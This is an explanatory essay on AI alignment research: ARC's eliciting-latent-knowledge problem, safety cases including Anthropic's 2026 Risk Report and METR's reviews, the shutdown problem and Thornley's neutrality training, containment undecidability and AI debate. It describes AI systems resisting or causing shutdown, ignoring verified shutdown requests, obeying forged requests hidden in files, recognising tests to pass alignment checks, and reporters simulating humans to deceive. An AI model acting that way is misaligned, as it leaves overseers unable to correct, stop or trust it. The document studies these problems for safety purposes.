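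To keep the case simple, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. Real AI models are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it would be strange for a good scheme to fail just because a predictor was simple, and they report finding similar failures in other simple cases.

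### The later rounds

In the next rounds, the builder first tries to improve the answers used in training, then to penalise the human simulator directly.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's case |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and supplies the true answers | The reporter simulates a much more careful observer |
| AI assistants teach people new science before they answer | Training finds some facts far more cheaply than science can, so people still lack them |
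| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | The best model contains nothing that people recognise as a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | The predictor is so large that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | The training questions are easy enough to simulate quickly |
| Penalise reporters that use late stages of the predictor's calculation | What people will believe becomes clear before what is true |
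| Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors | The reporter memorises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |

The first of these proposals rules out some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, so it will be rejected in training. But a reporter that simulates someone who patiently checks all hundred won't be rejected, and it will still fail if the AI system uses a weakness that depends on something no human understands.

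The penalty on complicated reporters fails for a different reason. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which might take 1,000 units to describe however large the predictor is. A direct translator needs a kind of dictionary, which might take 200 units for a small predictor but 5,000 for one that represents the world atom by atom. The penalty would then favour the honest translator when the predictor is small, but the dishonest simulator when it is large.

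Some of the breaker's cases are less convincing than others. Christiano and colleagues thought someone might find training questions on which honest answers really are quicker, and they left the penalty on slow reporters open for further research.

### The contest and what came after

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for more proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a scheme that handled the failures already described. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that in an early round the judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them. ARC received 197 proposals in all. According to ARC, 32 of them won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but none won the largest prize.

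Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to a solution, or to a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. ARC instead moved to a different approach to the same vault, which it described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The idea is to work out why the predictor normally predicts that a diamond will be seen, and to raise an alarm when it predicts this for some other reason. This requires a precise account of what it means to explain a model's output, which became a research problem of its own. In 2025 researchers were still discussing obstacles to the approach, such as how to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. In September 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who wrote the 2021 report, said in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might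 try to undermine human control.

### Four conclusions from the failures

Refuting seven schemes, or 197, does not show that no scheme works, because the refutations do not cover schemes that nobody has proposed. When ARC announced the contest, it said it had explored only a small fraction of the possibilities. Ruling out every scheme would require an impossibility result, a proof that covers all of them at once.

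There is a better case for a conclusion about what every working scheme must include. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that a scheme selects a reporter only by how well its answers match the supplied answers in training.
2. Suppose that some dishonest reporter gives the same answers in training as an honest one.
3. The scheme then rates the two equally, so it can't guarantee an honest reporter.

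A scheme that guarantees honesty must therefore do one of two things. It must include training questions on which every dishonest reporter does worse, or it must select reporters partly by something other than their answers, such as how they compute them. (A natural tendency of training to find honest reporters would also count, if someone could show that it exists.)

This conclusion covers every scheme that looks only at such answers, including those nobody has thought of yet, because the claim it refutes is that at least one of them can guarantee honesty. The argument about the edge of space also targets a claim that something exists.

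The argument depends on its second premise, which the breaker defends whenever the builder improves the training answers. The careful observer, for example, is a dishonest reporter that still gets every training question right. Nobody has proved that such a reporter exists for every possible set of questions. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better answers are not enough and that training must also take account of how a reporter works. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. All four penalties in the table meet it, and the breaker has a counterexample to each.

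The failures are also some evidence that the problem is hard, but the number of proposals can make that evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a single proposal has a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem if it is easy and a 0.01 per cent chance if it is hard, and that easy and hard are equally probable at the start. If 197 independent proposals all fail, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 0.88. If the 197 are variations on ten ideas, they amount to only ten attempts, and the probability rises to just 0.52. The contest entrants worked during the same few weeks and from the same report, so their proposals were not independent. The failures also show only that it is hard to find a scheme that works in every possible case, and one that usually works might be much easier to find.

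Finally, a scheme that survives is not necessarily good. ARC's stated aim was a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample". Whether a scheme meets this test depends partly on the people looking for counterexamples, who may miss a failure just as physicists may miss a rival theory. Survival is stronger evidence if those people have a record of finding faults in schemes that experts believed in, and if the scheme is specific enough for the breaker to attack. To prevent vagueness, Christiano and colleagues require the builder to add detail whenever the breaker needs it. They also regard a scheme that survives on paper as ready for practical tests, but a scheme at that stage is still far from ready for use.

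### A possible failure and a probable one

The breaker's cases are effective because the builder is trying to give a guarantee. "This scheme works in every possible case" is a universal claim, like "all springs stretch in proportion to their load", so a single exception refutes it. A single exception would refute "This scheme will work with a probability of at least 0.99" only if that exception had a probability above 0.01.

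Suppose the breaker finds three separate cases of failure, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. Each refutes the guarantee. Together they have a probability of only 0.007, so the scheme could still work about 99% of the time if there are no other failures. A single case with a probability of 0.2 would make the scheme fail far more often than all three combined.

Some safety researchers therefore play the game with probabilities. The builder argues that a scheme will probably work and lists the assumptions behind the argument. The breaker looks for a gap in the reasoning or an assumption less probable than the builder needs it to be. In this version, a long list of assumptions weakens the builder's argument, just as a long list of premises weakens a reductio.

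The builder can do better with several overlapping arguments. If three independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.9, an argument that needs all three holds with a probability of 0.73. If the builder instead has three arguments that each need a different pair, one argument still stands when any single assumption is false, so the probability that at least one argument holds is 0.97. This advantage shrinks if the same discovery could make several of the assumptions false.

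Critics of worst-case reasoning think it leads researchers away from the most promising schemes. The breaker says ordinary training might produce a human simulator, so the builder gives up ordinary training and designs something complicated. The breaker then finds a remote possibility that defeats it, and after a few rounds the two are working on strange schemes to prevent failures that might never have happened. The critics would rather run experiments to find out when training produces each kind of reporter.

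This objection is fair against anyone who treats a possible failure as a prediction. The builder can answer with the experiments the critics want in the version with probabilities, but in the worst-case version those experiments don't count as an answer, however good the evidence is.

Christiano and colleagues had reasons for accepting that drawback. A method that relies on people outsmarting an AI system may stop working soon after the system becomes more capable, perhaps with little warning, and experiments on today's models may not reveal this. Simple imagined cases are also quicker to work through than experiments. These are good reasons to look for worst-case failures, but not to abandon every scheme that has one. A possible failure is often most useful for identifying an assumption that nobody had noticed, which researchers can then try to test.

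The assumption behind the human simulator has become a practical concern. AI companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, which measure how far the models behave as their developers intend. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made the models better or has only taught them to do well on the tests. The same question arises in the vault, where a reporter that gives perfect answers in training could be a translator or a simulator.

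### Confidence from removing doubts

In many industries, engineers can't prove that a system can never fail, so they have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a way of judging such arguments that they call eliminative argumentation. On their view, we become more confident in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and then removing them.

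Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt. One of their examples is the claim that a light will turn on when someone presses the switch. The first kind of doubt is a reason the claim might be false, such as a defective bulb, a lack of power, or an unconnected switch. To rule out a defective bulb, someone shakes it and hears no rattle. The second kind is about whether this evidence is reliable, since the person might be hard of hearing. The third is about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Some bulbs fail without rattling, so the bulb could be defective even if the person's hearing is perfect.

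They express confidence as a count of the doubts removed. If an engineer has removed two of three doubts, confidence is 2|3, which is not the same as a probability of two thirds. Suppose a light can fail because of a defective bulb, no power or an unconnected switch, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and that no two of these happen together. Removing the last two doubts gives a count of 2|3 and leaves a 0.05 probability of failure. Removing only the doubt about the bulb gives a count of 1|3 and leaves a 0.03 probability. The light is less likely to fail in the second case even though the count is lower, so engineers need to know which doubts remain as well as how many.

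Even at a count of 3|3, which looks like complete confidence, the light may fail for a fourth reason. Goodenough and colleagues include this possibility as a doubt about the step from "these three problems are absent" to "the light will turn on". The doubt concerns the exhaustiveness premise, so checking the bulb more carefully can't remove it. If someone thinks of a fourth problem, the count falls to 3|4, although the light is no more likely to fail than before.

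### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of a similar kind. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long report on the risk of catastrophe from its models. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, which in this setting means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It supports the conclusion that the risk is low with eight claims. Several of them remove particular doubts:

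- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably or quite possibly prevent it, depending on the kind of misalignment.

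Another claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modeling means working out in advance how harm could happen, so this claim serves as the exhaustiveness premise (that the list covers the dangers that matter).

The claim about missed misalignment rests on four others, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are meant to make it "very unlikely", which works if they are independent enough.

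Passing several checks can be much weaker evidence against misalignment if the checks are not independent, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and each of four checks would miss the problem 30 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent and the model passes all four, the chance that it is severely misaligned falls to 0.2 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned model can recognise tests and so pass every check. The chance of severe misalignment then falls only to 2.6 per cent, which is thirteen times as high. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

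METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

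The review therefore separates the conclusion from much of the argument for it. Carnot's theorem was true although one of his premises was false, and the risk from Anthropic's models may likewise have been low although parts of the argument for that were weak. Refuting an argument for safety does not prove that a system is dangerous. METR (2026) had made a similar distinction in May about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating AI research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

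It matters which reason we rely on most, because some reasons last longer than others. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but a lack of capability protects them only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If we only count how many doubts have been removed, we miss that the most important one could return with the next release.

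Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they could expect to notice a high risk. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

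The reviewers' access affected which doubts they could raise. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version might have thought that doubt had been resolved. For its next review, of the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

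Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less time checking the claims in companies' safety cases. Most of these claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence themselves and suggest dangers that neither the company nor its reviewers had considered.

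## When a proof of failure points to a better oversight scheme

An impossibility result is more discouraging than a series of failed schemes, because it rules out every scheme that meets a certain set of conditions. But since a working scheme must drop at least one of those conditions, designers can go through them and look for one they don't need.

### An agent with an off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not try to cause or prevent the press. Any systems it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

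They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An obvious design is to score the agent on its work if nobody presses the button, and to reward it for shutting down if somebody does. It is difficult to decide how large the reward should be. Suppose that the work is worth 10 points of utility, that someone has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button, and that the agent can either block the button or press it itself, losing 1 point by doing so.

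| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 | 14 | 9 | 17 |

The agent blocks the button if the reward is too small and presses it itself if the reward is too large. Here it leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. If the work becomes worth 30, a reward of 10 is too small, and the agent blocks the button.

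Designers could instead use utility indifference, a technique Stuart Armstrong proposed, which adjusts the agent's reward so that it always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down when told to, and it won't spend resources to change the chance of being told. But Soares and colleagues found that it has no reason to make the systems it builds obey the button too. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work, and the agent won't do it, because the adjustment fully compensates it for anything that goes wrong after a shutdown.

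The agent may also cause its own shutdown when it gets bad news. Suppose it values a coin landing heads at 10 and tails at 0. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which has a value of 10. The adjustment gives the agent the same value when the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

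Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of the two scores would work, but they did not prove it.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that apply to a wider range of agents. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The theorem has six conditions:

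- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
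- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Any such agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it would rather keep running, and will try to make them press it if it would rather shut down.

An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are also complete. For any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. Each short run can therefore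 tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. But if its preferences are complete and an idle day before shutdown is worth nothing to it, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown.

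Thornley then considered which condition developers might do without. They would have to be able to train a useful agent that violates the condition, and the violation would have to keep the agent from interfering with the button. An agent that can't think one step ahead would not be useful. An agent that dislikes tampering seems more promising, but it could interfere in many ways, such as hiding its behaviour, making threats, or building a decoy button. If developers trained it against some of these methods, they might not know whether it had learned to avoid tampering in general or only those methods. In 2024 Thornley found no condition that clearly met both requirements.

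In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the condition about tampering is less harmless than it looks. A request to shut down is evidence that something bad will happen if the agent carries on. An agent that cares about what people want would also distinguish between ignoring a request and acting when nobody had made one. To conclude that such agents would resist shutdown even in a catastrophe, Thornley needs further assumptions about how little they care.

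This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast, but they are just as useful for design. Thornley wants a safeguard that still works when training has given an agent the wrong goals, so its designers can't rely on the agent to care about people's wishes.

### Dropping complete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences, but starts from a model in which an AI assistant is uncertain about what a person wants.

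Giving up completeness does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent might have no preference between two colours of paperclip and still resist every attempt to shut it down. Its preferences would be incomplete, so the second theorem wouldn't apply to it, but it would be just as dangerous. Thornley therefore has to specify which preferences the agent should lack, show that lacking them would help, and find a way to train such an agent.

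The specification is called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a whole run of the agent, up to its shutdown. The agent may have any preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent without a preference is one that chooses at random.

Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. He calls such an agent neutral. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short run, scoring 10, or a long run, scoring 20, and can give up one point to make the long run 90 per cent likely. An ordinary maximiser would do so, because its average score would rise from 15 to 18. A neutral agent compares the scores at each length, so it refuses, because it would get 9 instead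 of 10 in a short run and 19 instead of 20 in a long one.

This result doesn't depend on the agent having good goals. An agent that cares only about making paperclips would also refuse to give up anything for a longer run.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train such an agent, developers put it through the same small task many times without letting it remember earlier attempts. In each attempt it can collect coins, and it can choose a shorter or a longer run. For a coin of value c on attempt number i, its reward is

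λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of earlier attempts in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. On the fifth attempt, the reward is multiplied by 0.81 if the agent chose this length all four times before, and by 1.23 if it never did. Variety pays, but an agent without a memory can't alternate on purpose. The best it can do is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

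Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first used this reward on simple agents that moved around a grid, and it worked. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. On a scale where 1 means choosing short and long runs equally often, the agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. An agent that always scored 0.75 would choose one length nearly 80 per cent of the time, so these agents were far from perfectly neutral. But for runs of the same length, they collected 11 or 18 per cent more on the new grids than agents with ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

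*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version from June 2026, also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs. On 500 new choices of the same kind, both models became almost perfectly neutral. To test for the behaviour that Thornley's theorem predicts, the team then gave them 500 choices of a kind not used in training, in which a model could lower its score at every length to make a longer run more likely.

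| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of choices on which paying was the likeliest option | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly moved both models in the right direction. More random choices alone would only have moved them toward 0.5, but Llama moved further away from 0.5 and Qwen moved past it. A perfectly neutral agent, however, would never pay. A model with a 0.3 chance of paying on each of ten independent choices would have a 0.97 chance of paying at least once.

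The team also tested the models in cases where influencing shutdown did not lower the score, or raised it at every length. Qwen responded sensibly, but Llama became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. Both models chose from written options, which is much simpler than doing a long task on a real computer.

Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. Suppose that an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or delay its shutdown and collect a thousand. A neutral agent chooses the long run only half the time, so it averages about 500 coins. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with agents whose runs have the same length. With two possible lengths, the agent can lose at most half of what it could have collected, but with a hundred lengths, only the longest of which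 is worth much, it could lose nearly everything. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the wider world, where they can't simply choose how long they will run. The team plans to test this.

Tests on stronger models have mostly measured how bad the problem is. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and gave seven current models a way to check each request's digital signature. None of the models had Thornley's kind of training. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on working anyway.

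Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read, again without a signature check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. An agent can't obey every genuine request and ignore every false one unless it can tell them apart. Designers of real systems can't assume, as Thornley's theorems do, that nobody can fake the button.

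### Checking programs before they run

People might try to avoid the shutdown problem by inspecting AI systems in advance and running only the harmless ones. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general procedure could do this. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop or run forever.

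Turing's proof is by contradiction. It assumes that some checker can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so there is no such checker.

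The argument about harm adds one step. Any program can be turned into a new one that runs the original in isolation, so that it can't harm anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if the original stops. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore always determine whether a program stops, which is impossible.

No checker, then, can handle every program, always give an answer, and always be right. But any two of these are possible together. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a verdict, and people can refuse to run any program marked "don't know". The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular AI system is impossible to check. For example, it is easy to verify that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

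Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every possible program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, and drop the requirement to handle every program. Developers could start with a limited set of operations proved to be aligned, and build systems only from those. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

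Programmers already know how to restrict programs in this way. If a language allows only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program in it stops, and programmers can still use it to sort lists or add up accounts. They can't write some programs that a less restricted language would allow, but they never have to ask whether a program will stop.

It is harder to guarantee that a program is harmless than that it stops. Two operations may each be safe but dangerous together, as when one machine opens a gas valve and another lights a flame. Developers would have to prove that combining safe operations always gives a safe system. They would also need a precise definition of harm, and Melo and colleagues treat capturing human values in such a definition as a separate problem.

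A guarantee that a program stops doesn't make it practical to check, either. Someone could in principle run the program on every input, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs of just 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof could cover all of them at once, if someone could find it.

Above all, no one has yet shown that developers could build a capable AI system from such operations. Today's models learn their behaviour from data and aren't assembled from parts with known effects. The undecidability argument is a good reason to consider a restricted class of systems, but it gives no reason to expect that any system in that class would be as useful as current ones.

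### Arguments too long to judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which one has won. The hope is that people can judge an argument about a question they couldn't answer themselves. If the argument is too long to read, one system can divide it into smaller claims. The other picks a claim to attack, the first divides that claim in turn, and they go on until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

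This works only if the other system can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Beth Barnes's work in 2020, in which the question is whether a number is prime. Suppose a dishonest system says that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 22, none from 23 to 44, none from 45 to 66, and none from 67 to 89. (These ranges are enough, since a number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root.) The last claim is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

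Finding the false claim is easy with a number this small. But suppose the number has hundreds of digits and neither system can find its factors. A quick test can still show that the number is not prime without finding a factor. The honest system then knows that one of its opponent's claims is false, but not which one. If there are a hundred claims, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one. If the opponent then divides that claim into a hundred more, the chance of finding the mistake falls to 0.01 per cent.

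The judge can't solve this by changing who wins when nobody finds a mistake. If the system that made the argument wins, dishonest systems will make long arguments with well-hidden mistakes. If it loses, honest systems can't use long arguments. The example refutes this form of debate, but it doesn't prove that every form fails.

In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first system, called the prover, still divides its argument into claims. The second, called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates.

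As a simplified example, suppose exactly one of a hundred claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.99. The prover can't gain from a challenge, because it doesn't know which estimates are too low and which one is too high. If the conclusion depends on all hundred claims and the judge treats the estimates as independent, its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The judge therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though nobody has found the mistake.

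But an estimator could also use this against an honest prover. Even if all hundred claims are true, the estimator can give each a probability of 0.99. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.01, so the prover gains very little by challenging one, yet the conclusion again appears to have a probability of 0.37. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assumes that the honest argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs only 90 of its hundred claims to be true is stable in this sense, because its conclusion is still almost certain when each claim has a probability of 0.99.

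They prove that, given stability, an honest system can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. In the older form of debate, the honest system might have had to solve a problem too hard for either side.

The theorem doesn't establish how many important questions have stable arguments. An ordinary mathematical proof isn't stable, because one false step can invalidate it. An argument from many separate measurements may be stable, but they could all be wrong if the same faulty instrument produced them. The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the end, and training has to produce systems that play well enough for the theorem to apply. Researchers can study these questions with experiments, but the proof can't settle them.

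### Whether a repair only moves the difficulty

Each of these repairs replaces one difficulty with another. Thornley's proposal works only if training can make agents reliably neutral, restricting the class of programs helps only if the class contains something useful, and the new form of debate works only if stable arguments are common. A critic could say that the repairs leave the original problem unsolved and make it harder to see.

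Some difficulties return. Soares and colleagues rejected utility indifference partly because the agent had no reason to make the systems it built obey the button. When a reader asked whether neutral agents might build agents that resist shutdown, the reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee they won't. It added that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would probably have to train it, and would then have the same trouble controlling it that people have. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice. These arguments suggest the danger is smaller, but they don't provide the guarantee that Soares and colleagues wanted.

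Incomplete preferences cause problems elsewhere in decision theory. The standard axiom of Independence requires that adding the same extra possibility to two gambles not change an agent's preference between them. Under another plausible rule, Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the two conflict if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up Independence.

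Thornley's neutral agent already violates Independence. Suppose that gambles X and Y each give it an equal chance of a short or a long run. X gives a score of 3 in a short run and 0 in a long one, and Y gives 0 in a short run and 2 in a long one. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, it prefers X, because 3 is more than 2. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. On heads the agent gets the gamble it chose, and on tails it gets a short run with a score of 0.

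| | Average score in a short run | Average score in a long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X after the coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y after the coin toss | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent now prefers Y, although the coin adds the same possibility to both gambles. It would choose Y before the toss and, if the coin landed heads, might pay to switch to X. Thornley answers a similar worry about incomplete preferences by saying that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley replies that designers need only know whether an agent can do it. That seems right for an engineering problem, though developers would also have to train agents to stick to their plans and test whether they do.

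Replacing one difficulty with another can still be progress if the new one is easier to deal with. Thornley thinks neutrality should be easier to teach than a general dislike of tampering. Developers can always see how long a run lasted and reward the agent accordingly, whereas they may not recognise a new kind of manipulation. The team plans to test this by training agents to meet different conditions and comparing how well each kind of training carries over to new situations. Researchers could run a similar test for debate by collecting long arguments that experts accept, slightly lowering the probability of each step, and seeing how many of the conclusions still hold.
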